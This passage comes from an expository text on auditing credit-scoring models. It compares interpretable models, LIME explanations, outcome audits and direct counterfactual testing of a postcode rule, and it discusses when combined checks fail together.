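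Lending provides contrary evidence too. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, studied how a regulator should control a lender whose aims differ from its own. When they applied their analysis to consumer credit, complex models under well-designed oversight did better than simple, fully transparent ones for both the lender and the regulator. A small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot to a lender with millions of customers, and to applicants whom a cruder model would have refused.

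Readable models don't guarantee that anyone will notice a fault. Some of the data scientists Kaur and colleagues tested had additive models, yet many in the group as a whole missed problems in the data. Few people could follow a tree with more than 1,000 nodes, even though it is open to inspection. Rudin's weaker proposal, which avoids some of these objections, would require anyone introducing a black-box model to report how accurate the best interpretable alternatives are. A regulator could then ask whether the extra accuracy justifies using the black box.

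### Explanations as one check among several

Many defenders of explanations accept most of these criticisms and recommend using explanations alongside validation and outcome audits. Every check misses something. An outcome audit of the postcode lender, for example, shows that outcomes differ between areas, but differences in debt might explain this. LIME's small bar for postcode suggests that the model uses the address itself. Together, the two results give an auditor a better reason to investigate than either does alone.

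Combining checks helps only if they fail for different reasons. If three checks each independently miss a fault 30% of the time, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. If the same weakness defeats all of them, the figure stays at 30%. A good R², a stable explanation on rerunning, and agreement between LIME and KernelSHAP all rely on perturbed points, so a scaffolded model could defeat all three checks together.

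Blattner and colleagues found that tools designed to describe a model's average behaviour are generally inefficient for regulation, and that tools aimed at the specific conflict between lender and regulator do better. LIME's default settings produce such averages. A regulator worried about postcodes would learn more by changing the postcode on real records and checking the effect separately for young and old people.

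Direct testing may also take fewer queries than LIME. The 36 pairs of records that would probably expose the postcode rule take 72 queries. Testing all ten columns this way would take 720, while LIME uses 5,000 by default to explain a single applicant. LIME has a clearer advantage with text, where a document may contain hundreds of words and the auditor may not know which to test.
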